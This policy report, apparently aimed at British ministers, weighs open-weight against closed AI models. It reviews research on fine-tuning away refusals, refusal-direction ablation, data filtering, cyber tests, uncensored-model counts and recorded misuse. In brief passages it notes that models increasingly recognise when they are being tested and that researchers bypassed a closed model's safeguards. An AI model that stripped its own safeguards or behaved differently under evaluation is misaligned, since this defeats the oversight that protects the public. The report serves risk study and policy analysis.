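Tests before release are also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. OpenAI found that one model's reasoning about tests became so elaborate during training that staff struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. Open weights let researchers look for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity, though they don't remove the problem.

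| What outsiders need | Open weights | Agreement with a closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| To find faults before release | Rarely possible | Possible, and the main advantage |
| To see internal activity | Always possible | Only if the developer allows it |
| To study the training itself | Not possible from the weights | Only if the developer allows it |
| To let others repeat the test | Anyone with enough computing power | Only other approved testers |
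| To test a developer that refuses to cooperate | Possible | Not possible |
| To get a repair to every user | Each user must act | The owner can do it at once |

Some releases fall between open and closed. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 first and planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks because of the risk of cyberattacks. Outsiders could use that time to find faults while Z.ai could still fix them for everyone, though two weeks is short for a thorough test.

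Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and study models throughout training, and has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Apollo would gain business from this, but it is right that studying a finished model cannot reveal how its traits developed. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

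### Models that are open in name

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that companies use "open" to describe very different AI releases, some of which include little more than the weights. They also argued that even the most open release leaves a few companies in control of the computing power, data and software tools needed to build large models. This second criticism is mainly about competition, but it also matters for scrutiny, because many academics cannot afford to run the largest models.

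The Foundation Model Transparency Index supports the first criticism. For the index, university researchers score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had added new questions. IBM scored 95 and Meta 31, although both had published their models' weights. Open weights are therefore a poor sign of how much a developer has disclosed about its data and tests.

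Some developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights. It offers a tool that searches the training data for phrases in a model's answer, so if OLMo repeats a false claim, a researcher can look for the documents it may have learned the claim from. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so CrowdStrike could only guess at the cause of the behaviour it found.

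Swiss public universities released Apertus with similar openness in September 2025, leaving out material from websites that had opted out of AI training. Both projects show that developers can open their training to inspection if they choose their data with publication in mind.

But these models are far smaller than the strongest open-weight ones. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, compared with about 1.1 trillion for Amazon's Ergo, and far more people use Qwen or Llama. Researchers can therefore inspect these models more thoroughly than the ones that matter more to the public. Findings about training may carry over to larger models, but researchers can't use OLMo's data to find out why GLM-5.3 cheats. If ministers fund a British open model partly to allow scrutiny, they should require its developer to publish intermediate versions, full test records and, where the law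 allows, the training data.

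## Experiments on safeguards in open models

Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that China censors, removing a restriction that few people in Britain would defend. But the same kind of retraining can also remove a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon. This is the main safety objection to open release, and researchers have tested it directly.

### How long safeguards last after release

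A developer's filters do nothing once the holder of the weights switches them off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial.

Trained refusals last only a little longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards resist tampering. Other researchers had consistently undone these safeguards within several hundred steps of further training (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights).

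OpenAI ran this experiment on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that after further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general tests. So an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

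Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A British firm that fine-tunes Qwen on its own invoices should therefore retest the model's refusals, especially if the public will use it.

Researchers have also weakened the safeguards of closed models through the fine-tuning that some services sell, though the owner of a closed model can intervene. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data and further training can undo the safeguards of any open model. Developers can at best make this slow and expensive.

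### Keeping hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI tested whether filtering training data could provide a longer-lasting safeguard, since a model cannot output facts it never learned. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text about hazardous biology from the training data of some of them.

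The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. The strict version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of those in the main part of training. A less strict version had a small language model check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The team tested the models' knowledge of harmless facts related to biological weapons. On the standard test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test that did not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

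The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. It also tested circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training to disrupt how a model processes a hazardous subject.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Works | Works |
| Further training on unrelated text | Still works | Soon fails |
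| Further training on hazardous subjects | Resists up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Fails far sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Works |
| Further training, with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails |

Filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the safeguards added afterwards. But O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost less than £100 at £2.50 an hour for each chip, so an attacker could probably afford to continue for longer. Good training data is harder to get. The team used an existing collection of documents that, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

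The failure when the prompt contains the answer is serious because many models can now search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring about simple facts than about advice, because a model that was not trained on a subject may still help a novice understand a difficult paper. Multiple-choice questions do not measure that kind of help.

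The team also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology. This did not work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with the subject.

These models were small, hadn't been trained to act as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The results are good evidence that filtering can work, but they don't establish that it would work on a model like Kimi K3.

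Filtering also has to happen before a model learns the material. A British developer that trained a model from scratch could filter the data, but one that fine-tuned Qwen would inherit whatever Alibaba had left in. Because adapting foreign models is the cheaper policy, most British projects could not use the best safeguard these experiments found.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers usually test how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but this test is of little use for an open model if people can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best methods to train versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology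 or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

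On the first question, the team compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two performed about equally. The altered model did better than human experts on long written questions but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

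On the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The altered version was generally the most capable in biology, though often by a small margin. In the tests with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

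OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company released it. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, but it published the results that made gpt-oss look worse than its rivals, including the finding that the model might add a small amount of biological risk.

In the hacking tests, extra training barely helped, and every model, including o3, scored zero on simulated computer networks unless it received hints. The models failed mostly because they were generally weak at long tasks. For example, they misjudged how long commands would take and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks, so the 2025 result does not show that current open models are safe.

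Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Part of the reason may be that O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their strict filter flagged. A model trained on half of the relevant papers may still learn most of the facts, because papers repeat one another. The two teams also used very different models and tests.

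Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each release only with existing models lets small increases in risk accumulate. If developers may publish any model that scores up to three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points. The team therefore recommends that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skill

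Moonshot faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The new model had become much better at attacking software, and Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* that Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to write a working attack. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

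| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Few developers publish a comparison of a model with and without a safeguard, and Moonshot deserves credit for doing so. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still far better at attacking software than its predecessor.

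Even that small effect is uncertain. All four scores exactly match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, removing the data made a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be luck. Moonshot may have used 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the result somewhat firmer. CAISI had a similar problem with Kimi K3, and gave it a wider range of uncertainty than other models because it had tested K3's cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

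There are two likely reasons the cuts achieved so little. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Second, hacking overlaps with ordinary programming far more than knowledge of biological weapons overlaps with general knowledge. For example, a model that can find and fix a memory error in a large program has much of the skill it needs to exploit one.

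*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule of staying behind closed models sets no upper limit, because Moonshot could publish a more dangerous model each time they improved. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The PHP audit supports this in principle, although it used OpenAI's tools.

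The UK's AISI has since tested the released model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three simulated networks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not need to remove its safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

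AISI's result is stronger evidence than Moonshot's own test, because AISI has no stake in the model and its tasks require a complete attack on a network. The result also makes the debate about removing refusals partly irrelevant for hacking, because the strongest open-weight model was willing to attempt these attacks as published, and removing security data had not stopped it from succeeding.

### Problems that remain unsolved

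Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. For example, nobody can yet predict which abilities filtering the training data will remove. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well on narrow topics within one. It also fails to stop general bad behaviour such as writing abuse. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into producing it, perhaps because a model has to be able to recognise abuse to avoid it.

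Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. If a developer removed all of it, the model could not help a British hospital find vulnerabilities in its own network. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, and the small effect in Moonshot's case is one discouraging result.

Larger models may also need stricter filtering, because they can learn a fact from fewer examples. The filter has to work in every language in the training data, and missing one could leave hazardous material in. A developer may not discover such a mistake until the end of a long training run, when the only complete remedy is to start again. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, since a capable model could work out something dangerous from harmless facts.

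Removing knowledge from a model after training would avoid the cost of retraining it from scratch. But most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap examined appeared to hide knowledge rather than erase it, which makes the knowledge easier to recover.

### The attackers that the tests assume

Readers can learn little from a safety test unless they know what kind of attacker it is meant to represent. Zhang (2026) found in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave this unstated or describe it inconsistently. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing.

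The experiments assume very different attackers, so their results can't be ranked on a single scale of safety. OpenAI imagined an expert team with more than $1 million to spend on computing. O'Brien and colleagues gave their attacker specialist documents but less than £100 of computing. AISI used Kimi as Moonshot had published it, which comes closest to what an ordinary criminal would do.

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This is a fair point about fine-tuning, but a limited one because, as they acknowledge, one skilled group can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. At AISI's figure of $42 per attack, the cost of running a large model seems unlikely to deter many people from using one for hacking.

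Tse and colleagues want developers to act on warning signs earlier for open models than for closed ones. This is notable because they wrote their framework with staff from Z.ai, which develops open-weight models.

A worst-case test is most useful when the model fails even with expert help, because less skilled attackers would probably fail too. But the testers may have missed a better method. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

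A model's success in a test shows only that somebody could obtain the ability tested. The harm from a release also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often it makes the difference between success and failure, and how badly each success hurts the victims. None of these experiments measured the number of attackers. The biology tests consisted of questions and involved no laboratory work, while AISI's networks had no real staff or customers. AISI's result justifies preparing British networks for attacks by open models, but ministers cannot use it to estimate how many such attacks to expect.

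## Recorded misuse of open and closed models

Records of real misuse might show how often people use open models to do harm, which laboratory tests cannot. But even a proven case does not show whether publishing the model made the crime possible, because the offender might have managed just as well with a closed model, an older open one or no AI at all.

### What the offender could have done otherwise

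Marginal risk is meant to deal with this problem. The test that most people now use comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who blames open models for a kind of misuse to:

1. say who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
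3. describe existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law;
4. show what open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state their assumptions and how uncertain they are.

They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

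The 25 authors included staff at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which benefit from openness, but they concluded that open image generators had already done clear harm by producing sexual pictures of real people without their consent. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000. But fine-tuned open models let people with no skill make pictures of a chosen person, and no owner could block this use.

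In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in finding software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use models too. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. AISI has since seen Kimi K3.1 Pro complete attacks on simulated networks, so the 2024 judgement can't be relied on today.

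The result also depends on what a new model is compared with. A new open model saves a fraudster a lot of work compared with writing fake bank emails by hand, but it adds almost nothing to last year's open models, which already wrote such emails perfectly well. Similarly, a British firm that fine-tunes Qwen on planning law adds very little risk, because criminals already have Qwen. The same argument would not apply to a British laboratory that published a model stronger than any existing open one.

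### How small risks add up

Bengio and colleagues treat marginal risk as one way to judge open releases, but warn that it is hard to estimate. Like OpenAI's researchers, they worry that small increases can add up over successive releases. An earlier edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared this to the story of the frog in slowly boiling water.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most safety-critical industries judge total risk against a stable baseline. AI companies have no shared baseline and often compare their models with those of competitors, so total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

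This is a good reason to set a limit on total risk, but marginal risk still matters. A developer that withholds one model prevents only the harm that model would have added. A limit therefore protects people only if most leading developers follow it, and nearly all the leading open developers are outside Britain.

### Models altered to stop refusing

Some people remove a model's refusals and publish the result, which they usually call "uncensored". They can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, or by finding the pattern its activations follow when it is about to refuse and altering the weights to suppress that pattern.

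*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, people published about 89 originals a month. A free tool then let users remove a model's restrictions with a single typed command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

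*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models with a different method. The two figures are hard to compare because 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and counted the compressed copies separately. Neither figure is exact; 10a Labs, for example, used GPT-5 to sort its results without human checks.

Compressed copies make altered models hard to remove. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 originals. Another account, which had made 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models are still available elsewhere. However, three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could slow the supply of new ones by acting against a few accounts.

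These counts measure supply, and many people who download an uncensored model have legal uses for it, such as adult fiction or security testing. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than Kimi. Uncensored models also do not comply with every unsafe request. A 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74%.

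The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads. At least ten had more than 2.5 million, so the typical model probably had far fewer than the average. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as breaking its content policy.

### From altered models to crimes

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could serve legal or illegal purposes. GitHub users can star a program to show interest, and these averaged about seven stars each. One malware generator with 25 stars ran on an altered version of Mixtral, a model Mistral published in 2023. Many of these programs may never have helped anyone commit a crime.

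Criminals also sell access to chatbots, often under the name WormGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of these services. One ran on the open-weight model Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed model Grok, with instructions that got round its safeguards. So the existence of a criminal chatbot is not evidence that criminals needed open weights.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented an attack that used an open model. The attackers emailed government officials malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents from infected computers. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments say belongs to Russian military intelligence. Qwen probably added little, because a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's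 online service, so Hugging Face could have blocked it.

Some of the most serious cases on record from 2025 involved a closed model. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. It also found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases, with the model doing 80–90% of the work.

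In 2025, open models were further behind closed ones at the long, multi-step work that such attacks need, so the Chinese group had a reason to use a closed service despite the risk of detection. That reason is weaker now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's networks.

### Child abuse images and British law

Britain's best records of misuse concern images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, or nearly three times as many a month. Better detection could explain some of the increase, and the count does not show which models made the images.

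Offenders make these pictures mainly with image generators, whereas most British proposals about open AI concern language models. Image generators and language models need different policies. Kapoor and colleagues thought stopping the spread of image generators was no longer feasible, because many run on a phone or laptop. But they thought the authorities could act against versions tailored to make sexual images without consent.

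British law takes a similar approach to child abuse images. The bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence is aimed at tools made for abuse, so it need not stop ministers from supporting general-purpose open models. It is unconfirmed whether the offence is in force yet, since parts of an Act can take effect on different dates.

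### Why closed models leave more records

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local people did much of the centre's research themselves, apparently without knowing who employed them. The operatives used ChatGPT for other work, such as faking leaked documents. The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

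OpenAI banned the accounts. It also learned things outsiders could not have seen, because the Russians had used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their bosses. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), this exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operatives had run Qwen on their own computers, investigators would have had only the website, the articles and the forged documents. The ban doesn't stop the operatives from switching to an open model.

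Company reports therefore overstate how much closed models are misused relative to open ones. For example, 1,000 criminals might use closed services and another 1,000 might run open models privately. If the companies catch a tenth of the first group, and police find an open model on the computers of one in a hundred of the second, the records will contain 100 closed cases and 10 open ones. A reader might conclude that criminals prefer closed models ten to one, although equal numbers use each.

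The records are incomplete for closed models too, because companies choose what to publish and miss some misuse. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious it is remains limited.

Tse and colleagues suggest treating abuse of closed services as a rough guide to what people do with open models in private. This could reveal new kinds of misuse, but it can't give reliable totals, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to avoid a monitored service. They also point out that the owner of a closed model can add hidden marks that help investigators trace its output. Someone with the weights can leave the marks out or try to remove them.

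Many people run large open models through hosting companies, which can watch for abuse if they choose to. Misuse is therefore most likely to go undetected with models small enough to run at home, and more of it will go undetected as those models improve.

### The dispute over restriction

The critics' strongest argument is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone and could, in rare cases, lead to disaster. A developer can still publish a closed model's weights later, so waiting too long usually means losing some months of benefits, while publishing too early could do permanent harm.

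The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence that none will happen, as *Beyond the Binary* also argues. To use invented figures, if open models carried a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing £50 billion, the expected loss would be £500 million a year. Britain would still have a 97% chance of getting through three years without a disaster, and an average of past cases would then miss nearly all of the risk. Nobody knows the real probability, so critics cannot say how large a benefit would justify the risk.

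Zhang adds that attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Testing may also fail to rule out the worst cases. In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least restrict that model later, an option the developer of an equally capable open model would not have.

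Supporters of open weights, including Moonshot, reply that defenders need strong models too. Tse and colleagues say that open models let defenders examine their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. But this lowers overall risk only if defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The slow repair of PHP suggests that finding flaws is no longer the hardest part, and open weights do little to get fixes installed faster.

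Another reply is that restriction concentrates power and pushes people towards less careful suppliers. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels and to providers beyond Western regulation. He cites a study that found public cloud services in only 39 countries. The United States and China hosted almost as many of the cloud regions with AI chips as the rest of the world combined. If open models were restricted, countries that cannot train their own would depend even more on those two.

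Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. Neither involved a restriction on model weights, and office workers' use of banned chatbots is little guide to how criminals would behave. But the argument applies well to a restriction imposed only by the UK, because people in the UK could still download Moonshot's models from abroad.

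Gomes also points out that researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with only ten training examples and for less than $0.20.

### Release that depends on tests

Several proposals avoid a general choice between open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiered release, in which developers make a model more widely available only after showing that they can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues propose the most detailed version, which has three zones.

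| Zone | What the tests find | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Gives access to vetted researchers, or offers a monitored service, before deciding on the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a fixed limit, such as one for biological or cyber capability | Withholds the weights and reassesses the risk |

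They would set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, and would judge a model by the most dangerous ability a skilled attacker could draw out of it and by how well society could cope with the harm. Models well below the frontier would need only light checks, while an open model that exceeded the best closed ones would need an outside audit.

The fixed limits in the red zone partly address the objection that small risks add up. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether successive releases have changed what is safe to publish. Their scheme still depends on tests that can miss dangerous abilities and on developers reporting the results honestly.

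Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before it sold access. But it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks, which would give defenders little time to repair the flaws that a new model finds, given that the PHP fix took 71 days.

Tiered release is also largely voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* warns that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. Ministers cannot impose the tiers on Moonshot, but they could make them a condition of public money for any new British model, with AISI running the tests. If a project only adapts weights that are already public, withholding the British version would give almost no protection, even if the original should have failed the test. Funding repairs to British networks would then reduce the harm more.

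## The American access restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, and for almost three weeks nobody in Britain could use the one that had been on general sale. Critics object to open release mainly because nobody can recall a published model, but the restrictions showed that the ability to withdraw a closed model is a weakness for its users. The episode is the nearest thing Britain has had to an experiment on the harm of depending on closed models, though it was short and poorly controlled.

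### What Washington restricted

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws. On Friday 12 June, at 10:21pm British time, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those who lived in America or worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

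Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic got the same results from weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its tests were right, the order did little for security, because anyone could still do the same thing with a model that the US government couldn't switch off.

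Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend seeking an exemption for Britain. A source close to Donald Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more of programmers' harmless requests.

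Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said it had done this at the US government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The Digital Sovereignty Brief's *Cut off at the whim of its partners* (2026) puts the group at about twenty and dates the general release to 9 July.

AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order did not exempt it. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which it had never done with an earlier model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official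 calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a few weeks earlier. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

| Restricted access | Dates in 2026 | Who still had access | British loss |
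|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers anywhere | Users went back to older models |
| Mythos 5 | From 12 June | Some American organisations, from 26 June | Many large banks still had no access on 14 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | About twenty partners | A wait of 13 days |
| Early testing by AISI | September to October | American government testers | No test of Mythos 5.1 before its launch |

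### How much damage it did

Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, judged the disruption "minimal" because Fable had been available for only a few days. The Next Web, by contrast, reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost tools they had built on Fable, but it named none of them. Key's account is more believable because a hospital could hardly have approved and installed a new model in three days.

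Some software did break, though. In SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, described a conversation he had with the British head of a large cloud provider. Many organisations had set automated jobs to use whichever Anthropic model was newest, and when that model became unavailable, the jobs stopped without alerting anyone. The account is second-hand and includes no figures, but it explains how a three-day-old model could already matter to firms that had never consciously chosen it.

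An experiment also needs a comparison group, which Fable doesn't provide because American customers lost it too. Nearly all of them also had to wait for GPT-5.6. Mythos 5 allows a better comparison. CMS's *Goodbye Anthropic Road* (2026) cites a Reuters report that on 14 July many large British banks still could not use it, although some American institutions could. So for at least 18 days, these banks were looking for security flaws in their own systems with weaker tools than some American organisations had. The effect is hard to measure, because a bank rarely learns which flaws a better model would have found.

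Other harms would arise only if such orders became common. Key expects that British companies building on American models would then lag behind American rivals, and that American firms would have less reason to hire in London, where most of their staff could not use the newest tools.

The June restrictions were brief and spared older models, so they are weak evidence of how much harm a long cut-off would do. They are much better evidence that a cut-off can happen. Before June, a British official could reasonably have assumed that Washington would warn a close ally first or exempt it.

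### The committee's warning

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July, cited the restrictions on both companies as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the government must have a realistic plan for sovereign capabilities "or risk having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". Two days later she told the Commons that the ban had proved "there is actually a kill switch", as Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026) records.

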